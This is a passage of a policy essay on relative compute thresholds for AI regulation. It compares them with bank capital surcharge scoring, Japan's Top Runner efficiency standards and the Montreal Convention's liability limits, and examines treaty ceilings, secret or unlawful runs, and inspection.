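In 2011 the Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, adopted a method for identifying global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would damage the world's financial system. They have to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), which applied the method in the United States, used 12 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services are to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. For each indicator, the score is

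weight × (the bank's value / the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000.

The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, plus any others that the Basel Committee adds. A bank's total score is the sum of its scores on the indicators. A bank that reaches 130 points becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and has to hold extra capital of at least 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Higher scores bring larger surcharges.

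A bank's score therefore depends on its competitors. In 2012 and 2013, the combined total exposures of the banks in the sample, the measure of size, averaged about €67.7 trillion. A bank with €2 trillion had about 3 per cent of that. Size has a weight of 20 per cent, so the bank's size score was 59 points. If every other bank in the sample shrank by 5 per cent, its size score would rise to 62 with no change on its own balance sheet.

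Any one bank has little effect on the others. If the same bank tripled its exposures to €6 trillion, the others' size scores would fall by about 6 per cent. The total is a steady reference for banks because even a very large bank is a small part of it. Training compute is far more concentrated. A accounts for half the compute on the invented list, and H accounts for three-quarters once it is added, which is why the total performs so poorly in the table.

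### Shrinking before the year-end count

Supervisors calculate banks' scores from year-end data, so a bank can lower its score by reducing its activities in December and then expand again in January, a practice known as window dressing. Dropping into a lower score band cuts the capital requirement by at least half a percentage point, according to *Is window dressing by banks systemically important*, a research summary from SUERF, a European network of financial economists. Because scores are shares of a total, each bank that shrinks raises the other banks' scores and gives them more reason to shrink too.

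Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found, in a discussion paper for Germany's central bank, that banks behave this way. They compared G-SIBs with other banks in a global sample, which matters because all banks may be less active in late December. G-SIBs cut the exposures that determine their surcharges by roughly twice as much as other banks did, and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among G-SIBs that were close to a score boundary or already had high surcharges.

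Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger for banks that had more to gain and for banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Banks had attributed the pattern to seasonal markets, but Retail Banker International reports in *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* that the Basel Committee considers its own evidence sufficient to reject that explanation.

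Regulators have responded by changing what they measure. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would replace several year-end values with averages of daily or monthly values over the year. It would also narrow the score bands, so that crossing a boundary matters less. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing in October.

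Averaging would help less with training runs than with banks' derivatives holdings. Those holdings change from day to day, so an average is more accurate than a single day's figure. A training run has one total, which a developer cannot shrink temporarily, but the developer can move the date of completion or release. Averaging the record over the previous 12 months would make moving the date less rewarding, because H would raise the threshold in small monthly steps. D would drop out after one month, C after four and B after ten, instead of all on the same day. The threshold would still reach 3 × 10^26 after a year, so averaging delays the effect of an outlier without reducing it.

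Narrower bands are a better model for AI rules. Most proposed duties take full effect at a single compute threshold, so developers just above it have the most reason to get below it. A law could instead phase the duties in, for example by requiring basic reporting at a thirtieth of the reference run's compute, evaluations at a tenth and outside audits at a third.

The bank supervisors could also set their cut-off in a wide gap between scores, an advantage that is unlikely to last for any threshold that moves. In 2015, the Federal Reserve found that the eighth-highest American score was 146 and the ninth was 51, so no bank was just below a cut-off of 130. On Epoch AI's list, two of the five largest models of early 2025 were within 15 per cent of a relative threshold, and a threshold that rises every quarter would pass through any gap.

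### Why American regulators fixed the denominator

The Federal Reserve proposed two scoring methods in December 2014 and required each G-SIB to meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 was close to the Basel method. Method 2 dropped the category for services that are hard to replace and added a measure of short-term wholesale funding, such as overnight borrowing that lenders can withdraw in a panic. It generally produced higher surcharges. In the proposal, most of method 2, like method 1, was based on a bank's share of the global total.

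Several commenters objected that if every bank reduced an indicator by the same percentage, no bank's score would fall. A threshold of M(t)/k works the same way. If every developer halved the size of its runs, the threshold would halve too and the rule would cover the same models, so collective restraint would not relieve developers of their duties.

In the final rule of 2015, the Federal Reserve kept the relative calculation for method 1, which decides whether a bank is a G-SIB and sets a minimum surcharge. For the indicators that method 2 shares with method 1, it replaced the moving totals with constants calculated from 2012 and 2013 data. A bank could then predict its method 2 score and lower it by its own actions, whatever its competitors did. However, ordinary economic growth would also raise scores. The Federal Reserve decided against adjusting the constants automatically, partly because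 scores would then rise in a recession and force banks to hold more capital at the worst time. It promised periodic reviews instead.

Scores under the two methods moved largely in parallel from 2016 to 2019 and then diverged. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 per cent, while their method 1 scores fell by 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the difference to growth in the economy and the financial system. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, calculates in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the size score of a bank with a constant share of the global market would have risen by 29 per cent under method 2 and stayed the same under method 1. Walker reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (December 2026) that six American banks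 faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules.

The March 2026 proposal would divide most of the method 2 constants by 1.2, then adjust them each year by the three-year average growth in nominal American GDP, unless that average is negative. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. It had promised periodic reviews more than a decade earlier but had not yet corrected a drift of about 20 per cent. The largest training run grows by that much in six or seven weeks, so an AI regulator that relied on occasional reviews would fall behind much faster.

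GDP is an attractive index for bank regulation thresholds because no single bank can change it much. An AI law could similarly tie its threshold to the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. The largest training run would then have no direct effect on other developers' duties, and its developer would gain nothing by concealing it. But companies also use chips to run finished models. If that use grew faster than training, the threshold would rise too quickly and exempt runs close to the record.

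Bank data is checked more thoroughly than the data behind a relative AI threshold would be, at least at first. Banks report the same indicators every year on standard forms, national supervisors are responsible for their accuracy, and a Basel Committee team compares each submission with the previous year's. Even so, commenters in 2015 complained that American banks could not check the foreign data that affected their scores, and inspections had already led some banks to resubmit data and the Committee to revise the totals. Developers would have the same complaint about the data from other developers that affected their threshold.

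### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, bases energy-efficiency standards on the best products already on sale. Officials divide products such as refrigerators, air conditioners and cars into categories and find the most efficient model in each. They then set a target that allows for expected technical progress, and manufacturers typically have three to ten years to meet it. A manufacturer complies if the sales-weighted average efficiency of its products in a category reaches the target, so it can keep selling less efficient models if it sells enough that exceed it.

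Japan's economy ministry reported that products often improved more than it had expected. Refrigerators became about 55 per cent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, against a forecast of about 30 per cent. Air conditioners improved by about 68 per cent, against a forecast of 66 per cent. These figures don't show how much the programme achieved, because manufacturers would have improved their products somewhat anyway. Beating a forecast by a wide margin can also mean that the target was too easy, which is a particular concern when officials consult the companies that have to meet the targets when setting them.

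Critics have also questioned the measurements. Refrigerators used much more electricity in homes than in the official test, which Japan revised in 2006. Manufacturers had improved their test results, but part of the gain did not reach households. Developers could respond to a compute threshold similarly, by reducing the compute that the official count includes and shifting work into stages that it leaves out.

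Under the programme, a better refrigerator makes the next target harder for everyone. The leading manufacturer can therefore gain an advantage over competitors by showing its best product before officials set the target, as long as it can meet the resulting standard across its own sales. A larger training run, by contrast, relieves competitors of duties under a relative compute threshold, so its developer has a reason to hide it. Japan's success in getting manufacturers to reveal their best products is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would reveal their largest runs.

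The target also stays fixed until the year it applies, so manufacturers know what they have to achieve. Anyone, including a competitor that doubts the label, can buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use. There is no such test for a finished model's training compute, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's records and on whoever supplied the chips.

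## Relative thresholds in an international treaty

A national legislature can replace an outdated threshold by majority vote. Changing a treaty requires agreement among states that may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some of them may benefit from keeping the old number. A relative threshold would update the number without a new agreement. A reporting trigger that rises with the largest training runs keeps inspectors focused on the leaders, but a ceiling that rises with those runs lets the leaders keep scaling up.

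### When the parties cannot agree

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop the development of AI much smarter than people until someone can show that it is safe. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A council, at first only the United States and China, could change the limit by unanimous agreement. The head of the treaty's technical body could change it alone if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

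An earlier draft treaty, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. These meetings would not guarantee a decision on the threshold.

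Suppose a draft treaty requires reports on every run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run on public record. Negotiations then take three years, during which the largest run grows fourfold a year, to 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP. A fixed trigger would by then be 1/640 of the record, and the treaty body would receive reports on runs far behind the leaders. Under the formula M(t)/k with k = 10, the trigger would have risen to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

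The fallback also affects the bargaining, because a state that likes the result of a deadlock has no reason to compromise. Under a fixed trigger, deadlock usually favours states that want more oversight, since the treaty covers more runs every year. Under a relative trigger, it favours states that don't want the caseload to grow. Either advantage is tolerable when the treaty only requires reports. With a relative ceiling, however, a state that wanted to build larger models could reject every proposal and the limit would still rise. A treaty could therefore fall back on the formula for its reporting trigger and on the last agreed number for its ceiling.

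### Ceilings that raise themselves

A relative ceiling lets developers train a model with up to c times the compute of the largest run so far. If the record is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and c is 2, the ceiling is 10^27. Once someone trains a model of that size, the ceiling becomes 2 × 10^27. After n record runs, each as large as the rules allow, the largest run is c^n times the original record. The table shows how much the largest run could grow in a year.

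| c | One record run a year | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No growth | No growth | No growth |
| 1.2 | 1.2× | 1.4× | 2.1× |
| 1.5 | 1.5× | 2.3× | 5.1× |
| 2 | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| 3 | 3× | 9× | 81× |

A limit of twice the record might restrain nobody, because doubling twice a year gives fourfold growth, about what the industry has managed without a ceiling. The limit's effect depends on n, the number of successive record runs in a year, which the treaty doesn't control. If runs take nine months and each has to finish before the next can start, only about 1.3 fit into a year, and the largest run grows 2.5-fold. Developers with more chips can finish runs sooner and fit more into a year.

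A state could also do a record-size training run just to raise the threshold. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost roughly $700 million at 2024 rental prices, and a government might spend that to be allowed to train a model twice as large, even if the first model was useless.

Both problems disappear if the ceiling changes only once a year. It would be c times the record on 1 January, so the largest run could grow by at most a factor of c that year, however many records developers set. With c = 2, a thousandfold increase would take ten years, compared with four to five at the historical rate.

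With c = 1, no one may train a model with more compute than the largest training run so far, though anyone may use as much. This stops the largest run from growing, but models still become more capable as training methods improve.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training as well as the training itself, because they fear that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Training efficiency also improves in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Critics can fairly object that policing research is far more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea".

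Some AI safety researchers have suggested a ceiling that rises on a schedule rather than with the largest training run. Training above a lower threshold would require inspectors to be present, and training above a higher one would be banned by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that developers couldn't leap ahead when a pause ended. A board of independent experts could quickly vote to lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. A rise of about 0.19 per cent a day would double the ceiling in a year.

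A timetable has a large advantage over a relative ceiling, because nobody needs to know the size of the largest run and nobody can move the limit by training, hiding or exaggerating one. It works less well when the industry slows down. If the ceiling doubled each year for three years while no one trained a larger model, a developer could then lawfully train one eight times the size of the largest. A relative ceiling with c = 2 would limit each new model to twice the size of an existing one, which evaluators could have examined. A treaty could apply the lower of the two ceilings.

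### Pause proposals on this scale

The best-known call for a pause used a simple relative limit. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it meant models larger than GPT-4, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

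The pause proposed in the letter is a freeze, or c = 1, with GPT-4 as the reference run. Without the six-month pause, the largest run would have roughly doubled over that period at the usual rate of growth. Because the letter named a particular model, a developer that broke the pause would not have raised the limit for everyone else. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so no other laboratory could have known exactly what the limit was.

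The letter also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers should at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute". That would be a ceiling with c above 1, but the quoted passage gives no value for c.

Later proposals set their limits well below the largest runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, a fiftieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. An expert panel would revise the ceiling regularly, lowering it as training becomes more efficient.

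Scher and colleagues propose a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Because released models cannot be recalled, they add a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. They set the ceiling this low partly to leave a buffer against better training methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below the existing maximum.

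In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing frontier AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it concerns preparation for future coordination, not a change of speed now.

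In September, the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois went further, asking the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They want the laboratories to work together until safety research has overtaken the race to build more capable systems. They don't propose a growth rate for compute or any other number.

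That month, Anthropic's chief executive also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly to give risk prevention time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" agreed among companies in democratic countries. The newspaper's summary gives no figure for these limits.

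Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the numbers attached to them are waiting times. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The largest training run normally grows by a fifth in roughly six weeks.

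A waiting period limits how often developers can build on their latest model, which is closer to limiting n than c. With a 90-day wait between record runs, there could be at most four in a year, and fewer once training time is included. But the wait would not limit the size of the next model, which could be twice or ten times as large.

| Proposal | Limit | Relation to the largest run | How the limit changes |
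|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About equal in 2023 | Stays the same for the length of the pause |
| Two thresholds on a timetable | Left to negotiators | Depends on the starting number | Up a little each day, down by expert vote |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | One fiftieth of Grok 4 | Down as training becomes more efficient |
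| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | One five-hundredth of Grok 4 | By consensus of the council |
| Amodei, as Parekh reports | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None | By legislation |

None of the compute ceilings in the table rises automatically with the size of the largest training run. Their designers mostly worry about better training methods, which call for a lower ceiling, and a ceiling that tracked M(t) would never fall.

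### The airline treaty that adjusts itself

The Montreal Convention of 1999 already has limits that change without renegotiation, which cap what airlines owe for injured passengers, lost baggage and damaged cargo. Under the older Warsaw Convention system, states had to raise such limits by diplomacy. That took a long time because they disagreed about how much a human life was worth, according to *The new liability limits of the Montreal Convention 1999 take effect* (2019), a note from IISTL, a trade law institute at Swansea University.

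Article 24 of the Montreal Convention requires the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, to review the convention's liability limits every five years. ICAO adjusts the limits for inflation, using a weighted average of consumer price changes in the countries whose currencies make up the Special Drawing Right (SDR), the international unit in which the convention states them.

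New liability limits under the Montreal Convention take effect six months after ICAO notifies the parties, unless a majority of them register disapproval within three months, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2024)403* (2024) explains. In the latest review, ICAO sent its notice on 28 June 2024. IATA's *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memorandum from the airlines' trade association, gave 30 September as the deadline for objections. The new limits applied from 28 December. An airline is now liable for a passenger's death or injury, regardless of fault, up to 151,880 SDR, compared with 128,821 SDR after the previous review and 100,000 SDR originally, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024).

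The objection rule would suit a reporting trigger. The convention had 136 parties at the end of 2019, so 69 would have had to object to stop a change. In a treaty between only the United States and China, both would have to object, so neither could block an update alone. Each might accept that for a reporting rule, but would be unlikely to accept it for a ceiling on its own laboratories. In a treaty with many parties, most would have no frontier developers and could outvote the few that did.

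National law can automatically adopt changes made under such a treaty. Australia's *Civil Aviation Legislation Amendment (1999 Montreal Convention and Other Measures) Act 2008* defines the convention to include any revision of the limits that has taken effect under Article 24, so Australia doesn't need a new statute each time the limits change. Countries that implement a treaty on training compute would need a similar clause, because developers have to obey national law.

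The airline index is much harder to manipulate than a record training run. National statistics offices publish consumer prices for many purposes, and no government would distort them to change what airlines owe. A single developer sets the training record, and the state it operates in has a strong interest in the result. The airline limit also rose by only 18 per cent in five years, while the largest training run would grow more than a thousandfold over the same period at its historical rate. A six-month notice period would still be workable, because a late update leaves both the trigger and the ceiling too low, which errs on the side of caution.

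ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention* describes the purpose of the review as protecting the real value of the limits against inflation. The nearest equivalent for an AI ceiling would be to lower it every year to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would keep the ability of the largest lawful model roughly constant. A ceiling tied to the largest training run so far keeps constant only how far the next run may exceed it.

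### When the record run is foreign, secret or unlawful

Suppose a treaty sets its reporting trigger at a tenth of the largest training run to date and its ceiling at twice that run. If the record is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the trigger is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP. Then someone trains a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the record. The table shows how the formula would then change the trigger and ceiling if the treaty has no special clause.

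| Event | Trigger | Ceiling | Clause that fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state outside the treaty trains the model | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 | Count only the parties' certified runs |
| A party trains it secretly | Unchanged until discovery, then 4 × 10^26 | Unchanged until discovery, then 8 × 10^27 | Count only runs declared before training |
| A party trains it openly, in breach | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 | Exclude runs above the ceiling in force when they began |
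| Nobody reports a run for a year, and only the past year counts | No value | No value | Keep the last certified value |

Counting a non-party's training run would raise the parties' ceiling eightfold and end reporting on most of their models. Leaving such runs out when setting the reporting trigger is an easy choice, because the parties would only have to file some extra reports. Leaving them out when setting the ceiling is much harder, because the parties would have to stop at 10^27 FLOP while a rival used four times as much, and some would threaten to leave.

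How soon a developer outside the treaty catches up depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while an American–Chinese agreement might last a couple of years before anyone else did. They propose denying outsiders AI chips, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting their projects. A less drastic clause could require the parties to meet within a month of a larger run outside the treaty, and keep the ceiling unchanged unless they agreed to raise it.

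A training run doesn't raise the treaty's limits while it stays secret. This is unfair to honest parties, whose limits are lower than the formula would set if the run were counted. But if the run later counted as the record, a state that had secretly trained a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP could reveal it and lawfully train another with twice as much compute. Counting only runs that the state declared before training began removes that reward.

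If a treaty set its ceiling at twice the largest training run, one open violation would immediately raise the ceiling to twice the size of the unlawful run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and training can resume only with the technical body's approval. A relative treaty would also have to exclude the run permanently from the record used to set the ceiling, even if the technical body later allowed it to finish. It would have to exclude specially exempted runs too. The draft lets the technical body allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, and under a relative ceiling a permit for one specialised system could raise the limit for general-purpose models.

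If nobody reports, the last certified value works well as a default, particularly for a ceiling, because any state that wanted permission for a larger run would first have to declare one near the existing limit. A ceiling therefore gives the leader a good reason to disclose its record, whereas under a reporting trigger it gains nothing by doing so. But a ceiling also gives the leader a reason to exaggerate. If a developer claimed that a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP had used 10^27, the ceiling would double. Arms inspectors mostly look for hidden weapons, but inspectors enforcing a ceiling would also have to check that the declared computation took place.

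Certification solves most of these cases but makes deadlock possible again. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. If certifying a record also needed both signatures, either state could keep the threshold from changing by refusing to sign. The Montreal rule could prevent this. The technical body would certify the total, and its figure would stand after a fixed period unless a majority objected. Disputes would then be about how many operations a run had used, which is easier to settle with evidence than how large a run should be allowed to be.

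### What inspectors would have to check

To enforce a fixed ceiling, inspectors only need to confirm that no run exceeded it, but a relative threshold also requires a reliable total of the compute used in the largest run. Three parts of the draft by Scher and colleagues cover most of what inspectors would need.

The first is declaration. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would have to give the technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. The draft counts operations either in the format the chips used or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the count by using lower-precision numbers.

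Inspectors would then compare the declaration with the data centre. They could stay on site continuously, use tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to check the result. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If a state declared a record run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at such a site over that period, the operator would have to account for the remaining capacity. A declared run of 10^27 FLOP would exceed what the site could perform in that time.

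Chip records would show whether there are other sites. The parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. They would update a register of these clusters every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is plausible because production is concentrated: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, although China is building its own supply chain.

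The size of the ceiling determines how accurate these records have to be. The next table scales up Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. It also gives their view of how easily intelligence services could find a cluster of each size.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
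| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Possibly quite low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 3 years | Probably good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Very good |

A ceiling near today's record is much easier to police than one at 10^24 FLOP. A state would need tens of thousands of hidden chips to exceed it within a year, and the buildings and power use of a site that large are hard to conceal. By contrast, a thousand missing chips could exceed a 10^24 FLOP ceiling in under two weeks. These times assume that all the chips work together efficiently. Splitting them among many small sites would slow training today, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research into training across scattered locations. Better chips would shorten every time in the table.

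Surprise inspections, called challenge inspections, are the weakest part of the scheme. A party that suspects a hidden site can request one, and the state concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then depend on its own intelligence services, which would receive all the information the technical body collects. The draft also allows fewer foreign visits and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and Scher and colleagues concede that other parties may find this unfair.

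Controls built into the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists licences that a chip needs to work and tamper-proof limits on the number of operations it can perform. Under a relative ceiling, each renewed licence could include the latest limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that controls able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state are two to five years away, and that refitting existing chips would take another one to two years. Until then, a treaty would need inspectors in the data centres.
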